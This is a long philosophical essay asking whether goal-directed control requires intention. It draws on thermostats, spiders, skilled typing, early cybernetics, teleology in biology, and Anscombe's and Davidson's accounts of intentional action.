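# Does goal-directed control require intention?

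## The question and its terms

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what someone does and what merely happens to them. Many things keep moving towards a result and correct their course when disturbed, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this counts as control only if something intends the result. Since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers have usually explained action through intention. Spiders, fidgeting and thermostats each pose a different problem for this approach.

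### Four cases

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. When the air cools below the setting, a sensor closes a switch and the boiler fires; when the room is warm enough, the switch opens again. If someone opens a window in January, the boiler runs for longer. The thermostat seems to control the temperature, yet hardly anyone credits it with intentions. The householder who turned the dial did intend a warm room, so one could say that she is in control and the thermostat is her tool. But the thermostat would keep the room at 20 degrees even if she had forgotten the dial years ago.

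An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have the purpose of taking it from one place to another. The spider itself seems to be in control. It is harder to say whether it intends to cross the table. Most people would probably say no, but the lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* question how sure anyone is that spiders lack intentions, and point students to research on spider cognition.

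A person absorbed in a novel runs their tongue along the back of their teeth without noticing and for no reason. The movement is not a spasm, and they could stop at once if someone mentioned it. O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will*, describes a similar case, a stray impulse to tap the left foot while the mind is occupied with something else. Hornett (2024), in *Are there subintentional actions?*, discusses fiddling with one's hair and adjusting one's posture, which some philosophers regard as actions done without any intention. The person seems to control the tongue, mainly because they can stop it. It is less clear what result, if any, they are guiding it toward.

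In the last case, the easy one, someone decides on Monday to take the 9:40 train on Friday. They buy a ticket, set an alarm, leave early because of roadworks, and change platforms when the departure board changes. The traveller controls the journey and intends it, but probably doesn't intend to board with a particular foot first.

### Control, goals and purposes

In this report, an action is something an agent does, not something that happens to it. The word has narrower and wider uses. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* starts with a fire burning a log, where the fire is active only in a thin sense, then moves to ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, and finally to people knitting sweaters and making phone calls. Reserving "action" for cases like knitting and phone calls would settle much of the dispute by definition.

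A process is something still under way. Buttering toast is a process while it lasts, and it can speed up, slow down, move to another room or never finish. Once the toast is buttered, the buttering is a completed event, and nobody can change how it went. Control must therefore apply to processes, even where people describe its results as events.

The goal of a process is the state or result it works towards, whether or not anything represents that result. Governance is the adjustment of a process so that it stays on course when something disturbs it. These two ideas are not enough by themselves. A marble released at the rim of a bowl settles at the bottom, and settles there again if nudged, but few people would say that the bottom is its goal. Purpose is whatever makes a particular result the goal that the adjustments serve, and not merely the place where the process ends up. Theories disagree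 about what supplies purpose in the thermostat or the spider.

Control, the general relation in dispute, requires at least that something non-accidentally brings a process into line with a goal. If a gust of wind slams the window shut and the room happens to warm to 20 degrees, the wind has not controlled the temperature. Theories differ on what else control requires, and they also have to deal with indirect control. In an example from the earlier *Action* entry, a woman whose left arm is paralysed pushes it along a path with her right. She decides where the left arm goes and corrects its course, but it moves only because of what she does with her right arm. She controls the left arm indirectly, much as she would a shopping trolley.

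### Belief, desire and intention

To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it. A belief and a desire can together be a reason to act. In the current *Action* entry, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. But people can have both the desire and the belief for years without acting, as when someone wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a trip to the dentist, but stays at home.

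An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. The Friday traveller may have thought the 9:40 and the 10:10 equally good. Once they intend to take the 9:40, the choice is settled and they can go on to buy a ticket. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes an intention as an element of a plan that shapes later reasoning and conduct.

People ordinarily use the word "intention" in at least three ways. A person can intend to do something in the future (travel on Friday), do something intentionally (step on to the train), or do something with a certain intention (run in order to catch the train). People can also act intentionally on the spur of the moment, without a plan. The claim that control requires intention would therefore be untenable if intention always meant planning in advance, so its defenders do best to let any of the three count.

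Some of the disagreement about spiders arises because people use one name for different questions. Speaks (2009), in *What is a theory of intentional action?*, lists five things that such a theory might try to explain. Spiders qualify if the target is behaviour that the agent guides, but not if it is what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately. Speaks leaves open whether they qualify under the other three: actions done for a reason, actions to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and actions the agent knows about without observing them. Habits raise the same difficulty.

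### One event, several descriptions

Suppose someone flips a switch to turn on a light, and the light alerts a burglar in the room. Anscombe and Davidson both held that she has performed one action with several true descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar", because she didn't know he was there.

Control depends on descriptions too. If the bulb fails she will try the lamp, so her adjustments serve the goal of getting light. None of them serve the goal of warning a burglar, and if he had been asleep she would have done nothing to wake him. She controls what happens as a lighting of the room, and it merely turns out to be an alarm. (Alvin Goldman and others count the lighting and the alerting as two actions. On their view one asks which of the two she controls, and the problem survives the change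 of bookkeeping.)

In this example, intention and control have the same limits. The dispute is about whether they always do, or whether someone can control something under a description that isn't part of any of their intentions.

### What a person does and what a part of them does

A healthy human body holds its temperature near 37 degrees by sweating and shivering. This is roughly what the thermostat does, but it would be odd to say that the person is controlling their temperature, because some mechanism in them is doing it. Fetching a jumper is different, because the whole person does that.

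Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "subpersonal" in 1969 to separate two ways of explaining behaviour, as Drayson recounts in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Personal explanations deal with people, their sensations and their activities; subpersonal ones deal with parts of people, such as a subsystem that sorts visual inputs. Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to describe these parts in mental terms, as discriminating, evaluating or remembering. Critics objected that this was like calling hydrogen and oxygen wet because water is wet. They also argued that explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it leads to a regress. Dennett replied that the parts may resemble the whole closely enough for mental terms to apply, and that the regress stops if each layer of parts is less intelligent than the one above, until no mental description is needed.

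Dennett's distinction concerns explanations, and Drayson stresses that it does not by itself establish how a person's states relate to the states of their subsystems. That gap matters for the question about control because we need some way of telling when a movement belongs to the person. One tempting answer is that it does when the person intends it. Another is John Hyman's proposal, which Bianchi discusses in *On Action and Integration*, that a human action results from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. This proposal doesn't mention intention or the will. Bianchi is critical of it, but it shows that someone can distinguish the person from their parts without assuming that intention makes the difference.

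### Three readings of the claim

"Control requires intention" can mean any of the following:

1. To control a thing, one must intend that very thing.
2. To control a thing, one must intend something that it serves.
3. To control a thing, one must be the kind of creature that can intend, whether or not one intends anything relevant at the time.

Each claim on the list is weaker than the one before it. Anyone who meets the first demand also meets the second, if intending a thing counts as the limiting case of intending something it serves. Anyone who meets the second is a creature that can intend, and so meets the third. A counterexample to the weakest claim therefore refutes all three, but a counterexample to the strongest may refute only that claim.

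Typing is a case of the latter kind. Someone typing the word "from" intends to write the word, but it is doubtful that they intend each finger movement, and there is evidence that they could not say what the movements are. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes an experiment in which Logan and Crump had skilled typists, averaging 68 words a minute, type four-letter words. The typists were cued to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. Their speed and accuracy were much worse in the one-hand condition, apparently because they did not know which hand types which letter. Yet skilled typists are sensitive to errors in single keystrokes. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) also reports that skilled typists cannot identify the positions of many keys on a standard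 keyboard. *Typing expertise in a large student population* summarises an influential account on which expert typing uses two control loops, an outer one that retrieves the word from memory and an inner one that strikes the keys automatically.

If the typist controls the keystrokes, they seem to control something they do not intend as such, which is a problem for the first reading. It is not a problem for the second, because every keystroke serves the word and the typist intends the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a similar reply on behalf of the standard view, that the detailed routines for moving the body are usually activated automatically, in the service of the person's goals and intentions.

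A defender of the first reading could reply that a subsystem controls the keystrokes and the typist controls only the word. Another reply is that some intentions operate at the level of bodily movement; Shepherd cites Chiara Brozzo's view that some of the representations that drive such movement are themselves intentions. Lumer, in *Automatic Actions*, finds it hard to believe, at least at first glance, that seemingly automatic actions really occur without intention. A defender could also object that the typing experiments test knowledge, which is different from intention. In Davidson's example, a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may intend to make all ten without believing that he is succeeding. The example helps the defender less than it might, because the man at least has the number ten in mind, while the typist seems to have no thought of the left index finger for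 an intention to be about.

The reader's tongue is a harder case because its movements serve nothing the reader intends. If the reader controls them, the first and second readings both fail. Only the third still holds, since the reader is capable of intending. One could reply that such movements are not goal-directed. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of intentionality*, says this of a hiker who turns and runs from a bear. The hiker later says "I really wanted to get away", but according to Carruthers the sight of danger triggered an automatic urge to run, and the look of purpose is an illusion. Carruthers has a demanding notion of goal-direction. If a goal need not be represented, the hiker's flight may well have one, while it seems doubtful that the idle tongue's movements do.

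The spider counts against all three readings if it controls its legs and cannot intend anything, though both conditions are open to challenge. The thermostat also counts against all three if the device itself controls the temperature. If the householder is the real controller, the thermostat counts against none of them, since she intended the 20 degrees. (The same would be true if the required intention could belong to somebody other than the controller, but then we would learn very little about the controller from the claim.) The train journey fits all three readings when described as a journey, but it raises the same problem as typing if we describe it as a series of footsteps.

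### Why the answer matters

Criminal law treats controlling an act and intending a result as separate matters. Leaving aside special rules on negligence, the section of Queensland's Criminal Code set out in Queensland Courts' *Unwilled Acts (Automatism)* excuses a person for an act that occurs independently of the exercise of their will. It separately excuses a person for an event they neither intended nor foresaw as possible, but only if an ordinary person would not reasonably have foreseen it either. Suppose an idly tapping foot knocks over a candle. Someone who thinks control requires an intention to make that very movement will be drawn towards the first excuse, while someone who thinks the tapping was under the person's control all along will ask what the person should have foreseen. Michael Moore, as Bratman explains in *Moore on Intention and Volition*, holds that criminal punishment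 requires a voluntary act, which Moore understands as a bodily movement with appropriate mental causes, so it matters which causes are appropriate.

The third reading matters most for animals. The *Agency* entry describes what it calls the standard conception, on which a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, desires and the like. Together, these claims imply that a cat stalking a bird is not an agent, which many people would take as a reason to reject one of them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

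The question matters in practice for artificial agents. If the third reading is true, anyone who says that a program controls its progress towards a goal is also saying that it can intend. If it is false, one can grant the control and leave open whether the program has intentions. Dennett's approach also makes it fairly easy to attribute intentions, since it allows mental states wherever attributing them helps to predict behaviour. Realists about the mind require the right internal states, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have those. An account of agency can exclude artificial systems even if it requires no mental states. The *Agency* entry describes one that does so, by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). It counts bacteria as agents because they regulate their dealings with their surroundings and keep themselves alive through their metabolism.

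## 1943–1976: Purpose as feedback

The idea that a machine could have a purpose of its own grew out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that used tracking data to work out where a plane would be when a shell reached it. They also wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which Pickering traces to this project in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The concept of purpose had a poor reputation by then, mainly because people took it to mean that a later event could cause an earlier one. In the essay, they tried to keep the concept without the backward causation.

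### The 1943 classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies its own energy and passive if it doesn't, as with a thrown object or a bird soaring on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, and the paper calls it "teleological" only if it does. Feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to anticipate two paths, the target's and the stone's.

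Some machines are purposeful and others are not. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its behaviour depends on how far off target it is. This dependence is called negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal produces a change that reduces the gap.

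Rosenblueth and colleagues count some behaviour without feedback as purposeful, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for nerve signals from the snake's eyes to alter once it has begun. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The two claims are compatible if "some time" can be the moment before the strike, when the snake sees the frog. Another of their examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, is harder to reconcile with the requirement because no signal from the object ever reaches the machine. Presumably somebody aimed it, and one might say that the goal is theirs.

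The essay also bears on the first reading of the claim about control, that one must intend exactly what one controls. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that people who lift a glass of water to drink select a purpose rather than a movement, and do not command certain muscles to contract in a certain order. If the drinker still controls those contractions, then the contractions, like the typist's keystrokes, are a problem for the first reading but not for the second.

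### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a quantity x loses 2 at every step, while a controller adds back some fraction k of its distance from 20:

next x = x − 2 + k(20 − x)

Starting from 20, the first few steps go like this.

| Step | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 16.5 | 17.52 |
| 4 | 12 | 16.25 | 17.504 |
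| Long run | falls without limit | 16 | 17.5 |

With no correction, x falls indefinitely. Otherwise it settles where the correction equals the loss, so k(20 − x) = 2 and x = 20 − 2/k. Each step multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − k. A larger k makes x settle closer to 20, but this controller can't hold x at 20, because the correction there is zero and the loss continues.

A correction that is too strong is worse than a weak one. With k = 2.5, the sequence runs 20, 18, 21, 16.5, 23.25, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots in this way, and compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, they make wider and wider swings as it gets near, and spill the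 water. From this likeness, the researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

The example also shows that a goal can differ from where a process ends up. When k = 0.5, x settles at 16, though it seems natural to say that the controller is working towards 20. But the formula x + 0.5(16 − x) gives exactly the same numbers and describes a controller working towards 16 with no loss to offset, so someone who saw only the numbers could not tell the two controllers apart.

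Looking inside a device would help identify its goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how a car's cruise control works. A sensor measures the speed, a comparator subtracts it from a stored signal for the desired speed (65 miles per hour, say), and the difference opens or closes the throttle. The device detects only speed, yet it compensates for hills and headwinds. It controls speed but not fuel consumption, which varies as needed. The stored signal stays at 65 even when the car slows to 60 on a hill, so something in the device marks 65 as the goal. A driver sets that signal by pressing a button, but a person has no button that sets their goals, and someone driving without cruise control may see the speed limit and ignore it.

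### The ball in the bowl

Put a ball in a shallow bowl of thick syrup, with the bottom of the bowl at position 20, and let a steady current push it 2 units to the left at each step. In a shallow bowl the pull back towards the bottom is proportional to the ball's distance from it, and in thick syrup the ball's speed is proportional to the force on it. Its next position is therefore x − 2 + k(20 − x), where k depends on the steepness of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup. With k = 0.5 the ball comes to rest at 16. If the current stops, it creeps back to 20. (Without the syrup it would roll past the bottom and back again, and the equation would need another term for its momentum.)

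This equation also describes the controller. If compensating for disturbances were enough to have a goal, the ball would have one, and so would nearly everything else that settles after being disturbed.

The philosopher Richard Taylor raised a similar problem with a pendulum that a gust of wind disturbs, as Tugby (2024) recounts in *Teleology*. He had other complaints about the essay of 1943. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that on its definition a perfectly static object "behaves" if things move around it. He also noted that it never defines "correlation", on which its definition of a goal depends. In one ordinary sense the hands of a clock are correlated with each other, and the clock was meant to be a machine without a goal. Nor did he see how to pick out the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Plenty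 of torpedoes end up on the seabed, yet nobody calls the seabed their goal, and part of the reason may be that we know what navies want. (Though it is also true that they don't steer for it.)

*Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* is Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor's objections. As Tugby presents it, they were willing to find goals in things as simple as a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel, and held that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The test for a goal is to put the thing in different situations and see whether its behaviour changes so as to reach the same result. Its designers' wishes do not settle the matter, because a weapon could turn out to hunt targets that nobody intended.

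Taylor answered that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also pointed out that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. This counts against the view that behaviour is our only evidence of purpose, but it doesn't show what a purpose consists in.

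### Three attempts to say what is missing

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel kept to observable behaviour and tried to describe more exactly which patterns count as goal-directed. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would keep it from the goal. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. In his formal version, a change in one part would take the system out of the goal state if the other parts stayed the same, but the other parts also change and the system returns to that state.

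But the ball in the bowl is also plastic and persistent. Nagel replied that in a real goal-directed system, the disturbance and the correction are independent except for the link the system provides. If we disconnect a steam engine's governor, the spinning arms that regulate its speed, any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed of the engine. The ball's restoring force, however, is fixed by its position and the laws of motion. (Harry Frankfurt built a similar requirement into his 1978 definition of purposive behaviour.) Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, answers that the bowl is also a structure, and smashing it removes the link between disturbance and correction just as dismantling the engine does. Requiring greater complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that is complex but still not goal-directed. It hangs from a rubber band over an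 electromagnet, and its length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Requiring feedback from a sensor would rule out a bowl, which has none, but it would also rule out the snake's strike and probably some processes inside the body that seem just as purposeful.

In the 1970s, Larry Wright looked instead at why the behaviour occurs. On his account, something does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. A cat stalks because stalking tends to get it birds, whether it learned the habit or inherited it from ancestors that ate well. Rolling tends to take the ball to the bottom, but the ball rolls because the surface under it slopes, not because rolling has that tendency.

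According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Andrew Woodfield held in 1976 that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. The ball has no such state. Nagel objected that a tadpole growing into a frog has no such state either, because nothing in its genetic material is usefully similar to a belief or a desire. The objection is good if growing into a frog really is goal-directed, but Woodfield could reply that we only talk as if it were.

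### Missing goals, multiple goals and machines

A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. No route leads there and no signal comes from it, so it is hard to see how behavioural accounts can say that the salmon's goal is to reach it. The usual reply appeals to what would happen if things were different. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog would leave if the door opened, and perhaps that is what makes leaving its goal. But if it were freezing outside, the dog might put its nose out and decide to stay in, even though leaving had been its goal until then. Adding "unless its goal changes" would be circular, because goals are what the account is trying to explain.

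Fred Adams offers another repair, which is that a feedback system works from an inner representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Critics find it absurd to say that a thermostat represents anything to itself. Whether or not "represents" is the right word, the dial determines which temperature is the target of the switching, even when the boiler is too weak to reach it, as the number 20 did in the example above.

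Wright's condition fits the salmon, because its kind of swimming has tended to get salmon home. It fits a man looking for the fountain of youth less well, because nothing he does tends to lead him to it. Woodfield's account handles this case easily, since people often want things that don't exist.

When behaviour could have several goals, it can be hard to tell which one it has. A baby who cries in the night when nobody wakes may want milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying sounds the same in each case. Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, but he thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. He called the light the goal and the oxygen the function. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but accepts the distinction.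 It isn't clear, though, that Wright's "because" can always draw it. Where the goal is itself a cause of the benefit, as when catching prey leads to being fed, the behaviour occurs because it tends to produce both. Woodfield can say that a person who cycles to work to save money and get fit wants both things, but this doesn't help with plankton.

The accounts divide differently over machines. On the feedback theory, a homing weapon has its goal intrinsically, regardless of who built it or why. A thermostat meets Wright's condition because its makers wired the switch to close in the cold, knowing that this would warm the room. This explanation depends on the makers' intentions, which gives some support to the second reading. But if a weapon homes in on the wrong targets, nobody chose its mechanism for hitting them, so the "because" in Wright's condition would have to lie in how the weapon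 works now. Woodfield can include the thermostat only if its setting is enough like a want, though the setting is arguably closer to one than anything in the tadpole.

### Later answers from biology

The biologist Daniel McShea has argued since 2012 that a goal-directed thing sits within a larger structure, or field, that directs it. On his view, a bacterium swimming up a gradient of food chemicals may tumble off course, but the gradient is present wherever it strays and redirects it. This explains both plasticity and persistence. It also helps with missing goals, because a gradient can remain after the food has gone. A homing torpedo fits the account easily, since the sound spreading from the ship surrounds it. But the account doesn't settle whether the bacterium's goal is the food or only the highest concentration, and for the man seeking the fountain of youth, the directing structure would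 have to be something like his own wants.

The bowl is also a larger structure around the ball. Tugby cites McShea in support of accepting that the ball is goal-directed, though much less so than a missile. Bedau argues that goal-directedness takes more than a larger structure. A solar system may contain a small part that always returns to equilibrium, but neither the part nor the whole system need have a goal. If an animal's organ of balance were a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as an ordinary one does, but it would contribute to the animal's goal of staying upright. Bedau concludes that at least part of what the ordinary marble lacks is behaviour that does someone good.

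In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) look for goals where things can go wrong. Platelets in the blood start a clot when they meet a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Because they respond to this marker and not to the wound itself, they may also start a clot when the same sequence turns up on a fatty plaque in an artery, blocking the artery where there is no wound. The platelets have then made a mistake, while a ball that rests at 16 in a current has not. The approach handles missing goals well, since a response to a marker can occur when the thing it marks is absent. Hill and colleagues do not tie mistakes to intention or consciousness, and they doubt that stopping a clot depends on feedback about whether it has worked.

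But a mistake needs a standard, and theirs comes from survival goals, which they take as given. The possibility of error is therefore a better sign of purpose than an explanation of it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain where the standard comes from. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states into which a system tends to settle, like the ball at the bottom of its bowl. But they place these goals in a network of means and ends by which an organism maintains itself. A thermostat maintains a room's temperature, not itself. If a candle under its sensor keeps the heating off in January, this seems to be an error relative to what the householder wants.

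### Governance, purpose and minds

Governance does not require a mind, since a cruise control governs a car's speed without one. Purpose does require something that makes one result the goal. Several things seem able to do this: a setting with which the device compares its state, a history of selection or learning, or a want. A process is goal-directed when its adjustments depend on whichever of these is present. The thermostat's switching depends on the dial, and platelets respond to collagen because that response kept earlier animals from bleeding to death. The ball's return depends on no such setting, history or want. Adjustments can also come before or between movements rather than during them, as when the snake aims before it strikes and, if it misses, aims again.

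On this view, purpose often needs no mind either, though looking for something that has never existed probably does. Okasha is more doubtful, because a growing tadpole, a migrating salmon and a thermostat work in such different ways that they may share only the impression they give us of someone trying to do something. The alternative Okasha takes most seriously is an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. If the impression of trying is all they share, the thermostat has no goal of its own, so it can't show that goal-directed control is possible without intention. That seems too quick, since a thermostat keeps controlling the temperature even after everyone has forgotten how its dial was set.

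*Portia* spiders hunt by making detours that take them out of sight of their prey, and they appear to study the ground first, as if planning a route. Okasha reports experiments which found that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. The detour still has a goal and gets the spider there, but it is not evidence that the spider planned it.

If control were only goal-directed adjustment, the platelets would be a counterexample to all three readings. Defenders of those readings must therefore require something more, such as that the whole creature does the adjusting, though Tyler Burge later accepted that even organisms without minds can do this. Woodfield's view helps these defenders less than it seems to, because wanting something doesn't require having settled on getting it. An animal might want food and go after it without intending anything.

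## 1957–1973: Action defined by intention

From the late 1950s, Anscombe and Davidson asked what makes something an action, whereas the debate over feedback had been about what gives a process a goal. Both answered that intention does, though they disagreed about what an intention is. Neither offered a theory of control, but if controlling something is a way of acting, their work supports the claim that control requires intention.

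### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, and it does start from what people can ask each other.

If someone asks a woman why she is humming and she says "I didn't know I was", she refuses the question, and her humming was not intentional. She would not be refusing it if she said "for no particular reason". The absorbed reader from the first section would probably say that they hadn't known they were moving their tongue, so on this test the movement was not intentional. If they notice and carry on for no particular reason, it becomes intentional.

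"I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers the question "Why?", but it gives a cause, not a reason for acting. Anscombe saw that it would be circular to define the right sense of "Why?" by appeal to reasons for acting, so she described the range of answers that sense allows. They may mention something future ("to end the war"), something past that the action is done in return for ("they attacked us first"), or a motive that interprets the action ("out of curiosity").

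Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it, much as they know where their legs are without looking. Someone falling asleep may feel their leg jerk without looking, but they do not know in the same way what caused the jerk, and she counted it as involuntary. One objection is that a person writing has to look to know that there are words on the page. Her reply, quoted by Haddock in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, is that observation "is merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing".

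Anscombe's example of a shopping list helps to explain what is special about this knowledge. If a man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If a detective following him records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. An intention is like the shopper's list because it sets a standard that the action can fail to meet. A thermostat's dial has a similar role, although nobody would say that the thermostat knows what it is doing.

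In Anscombe's best-known case, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's water tank with poisoned water. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* sets out a chain of questions about why he does this. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping to replenish the water supply. These answers order the descriptions of his action as means and ends. He may also be clicking out a rhythm and casting a funny shadow on a rock, but these are not part of that order. If he knows about the poison but says he doesn't care, since he is only doing his job, that answer would keep the poisoning out of the order too, though Anscombe questioned whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. If he is sincere, his adjustments will fit that answer, since he would repair a jammed pump but do nothing if the poison ran out.

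Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions an extra feature that accompanies it. She also thought it a mistake to look for the real intention in an inner event that starts the movements. The word "intentional" describes events by their order of means and ends, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, this order shapes most of our descriptions of human and animal movement. The spider is then a less obvious counterexample than it seemed, because its steps are for crossing the table, although it cannot answer the question "Why?"

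### Davidson's reasons

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) explains acting for a reason by two states of mind, which together form a "primary reason". The agent has a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property, and believes that this action, under some description, has that property. A pro attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge. In the burglar example, a primary reason explains why the woman flipped the switch, but not why she alerted the burglar.

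Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action, which many philosophers at the time denied. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason for acting is not distinct from the action in this way. Davidson replied that the logical connection holds between descriptions, and that two separate events can have connected descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Action* gives the example of sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn and the exposure are still different things.

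Davidson's main argument that reasons are causes is that a person can have a reason for an action without acting because of it. Larry, who went to Gus the barber for a haircut, might also have wanted a cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If he went only for the haircut, something must make that the reason he acted on, and Davidson thought that only causation could. Some opponents appeal instead to what Larry would have done if Gus had sold no soda, or had stopped cutting hair. They treat such facts as facts about his goals that need no causal explanation. These facts distinguish the two reasons, but it is hard to see why Larry would have stayed at home only if Gus had stopped cutting hair, unless his wanting a haircut made a difference to what he did.

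### The spilled coffee

In "Agency" (1971) Davidson asked which events in a person's life are things that the person does. Suppose a woman spills her coffee. She may mean to spill the coffee, she may mean to spill what she takes to be tea, or someone may jog her hand. His argument runs as follows:

1. If she mistakes the coffee for tea, she doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still something she does.
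2. If someone jogs her hand, spilling it is not something she does, even though we can say "she spilled her coffee".
3. The difference is that the woman who mistakes her drink is doing something intentionally, namely emptying the cup.
4. Emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are one event under two descriptions.
5. So a person is the agent of an event if and only if it is intentional under some description.

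Mistakes fit the criterion. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, but misreading a sign is a way of reading it, and people read signs intentionally. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, is still the agent of the *Bismarck*'s sinking. If a wave throws him against the firing button, the ship still sinks, but he is not the agent.

The examples don't establish the criterion, because guidance would separate them equally well. The woman who empties her cup guides it, and the woman whose hand someone jogs does not. Davidson looked for a causal account of agency that did not mention intention and reported finding none. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman reject the criterion in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998). They hold that inanimate things can be agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description. The reader's unnoticed tongue movements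 might be such actions. Davidson would have to find a description under which they are intentional or deny that the reader is doing anything.

Agency in Davidson's sense also extends to effects that no one controlled, as with the burglar. If the queen pours poison into the king's ear by moving her hand, and he dies, she has killed him. Davidson argued that the killing is the same event as the movement of her hand, since once she has poured the poison there is nothing left for her to do. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he wrote, though he later added that the sentence was misleading out of context.

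If we nevertheless apply the criterion to control, controlling an event would require intending it under some description, though not necessarily the one under which one controls it. This doesn't support the first reading, on which people must intend the very thing they control. Davidson's remarks about shoelaces don't support it either. Most people can't say how their fingers move when they tie a lace, but he held that they know and intend the movements under a trivial description, as whatever movements it takes to tie the lace. In the same way, the typist could intend whatever movements it takes to write "from". The typist would then intend the keystrokes only as means to the word, which is what the second reading requires. The trivial description doesn't specify which finger should move, so intending the movements under it cannot by itself explain why one finger moves and not another.

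### Why intention became a separate state

In 1963 Davidson thought that intention was nothing beyond the primary reason and the action. Suppose James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother. Davidson held that the phrase "the intention" redescribes James's churchgoing by indicating why he went, and doesn't name anything in James. James has some pro attitude towards pleasing her and believes that going to church will do it. This account avoided mysterious acts of will, but it worked only when there was an action to redescribe.

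Often an intention has no corresponding action. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson considered someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. The intention can't be a redescription of the act of building, because no such act occurs, so it must be a state of the person. It would be strange if that state played no part once the work began. Someone writing the word "action" already intends to write the "c" while writing the "a", and their attitude to writing the whole word need not change when they start.

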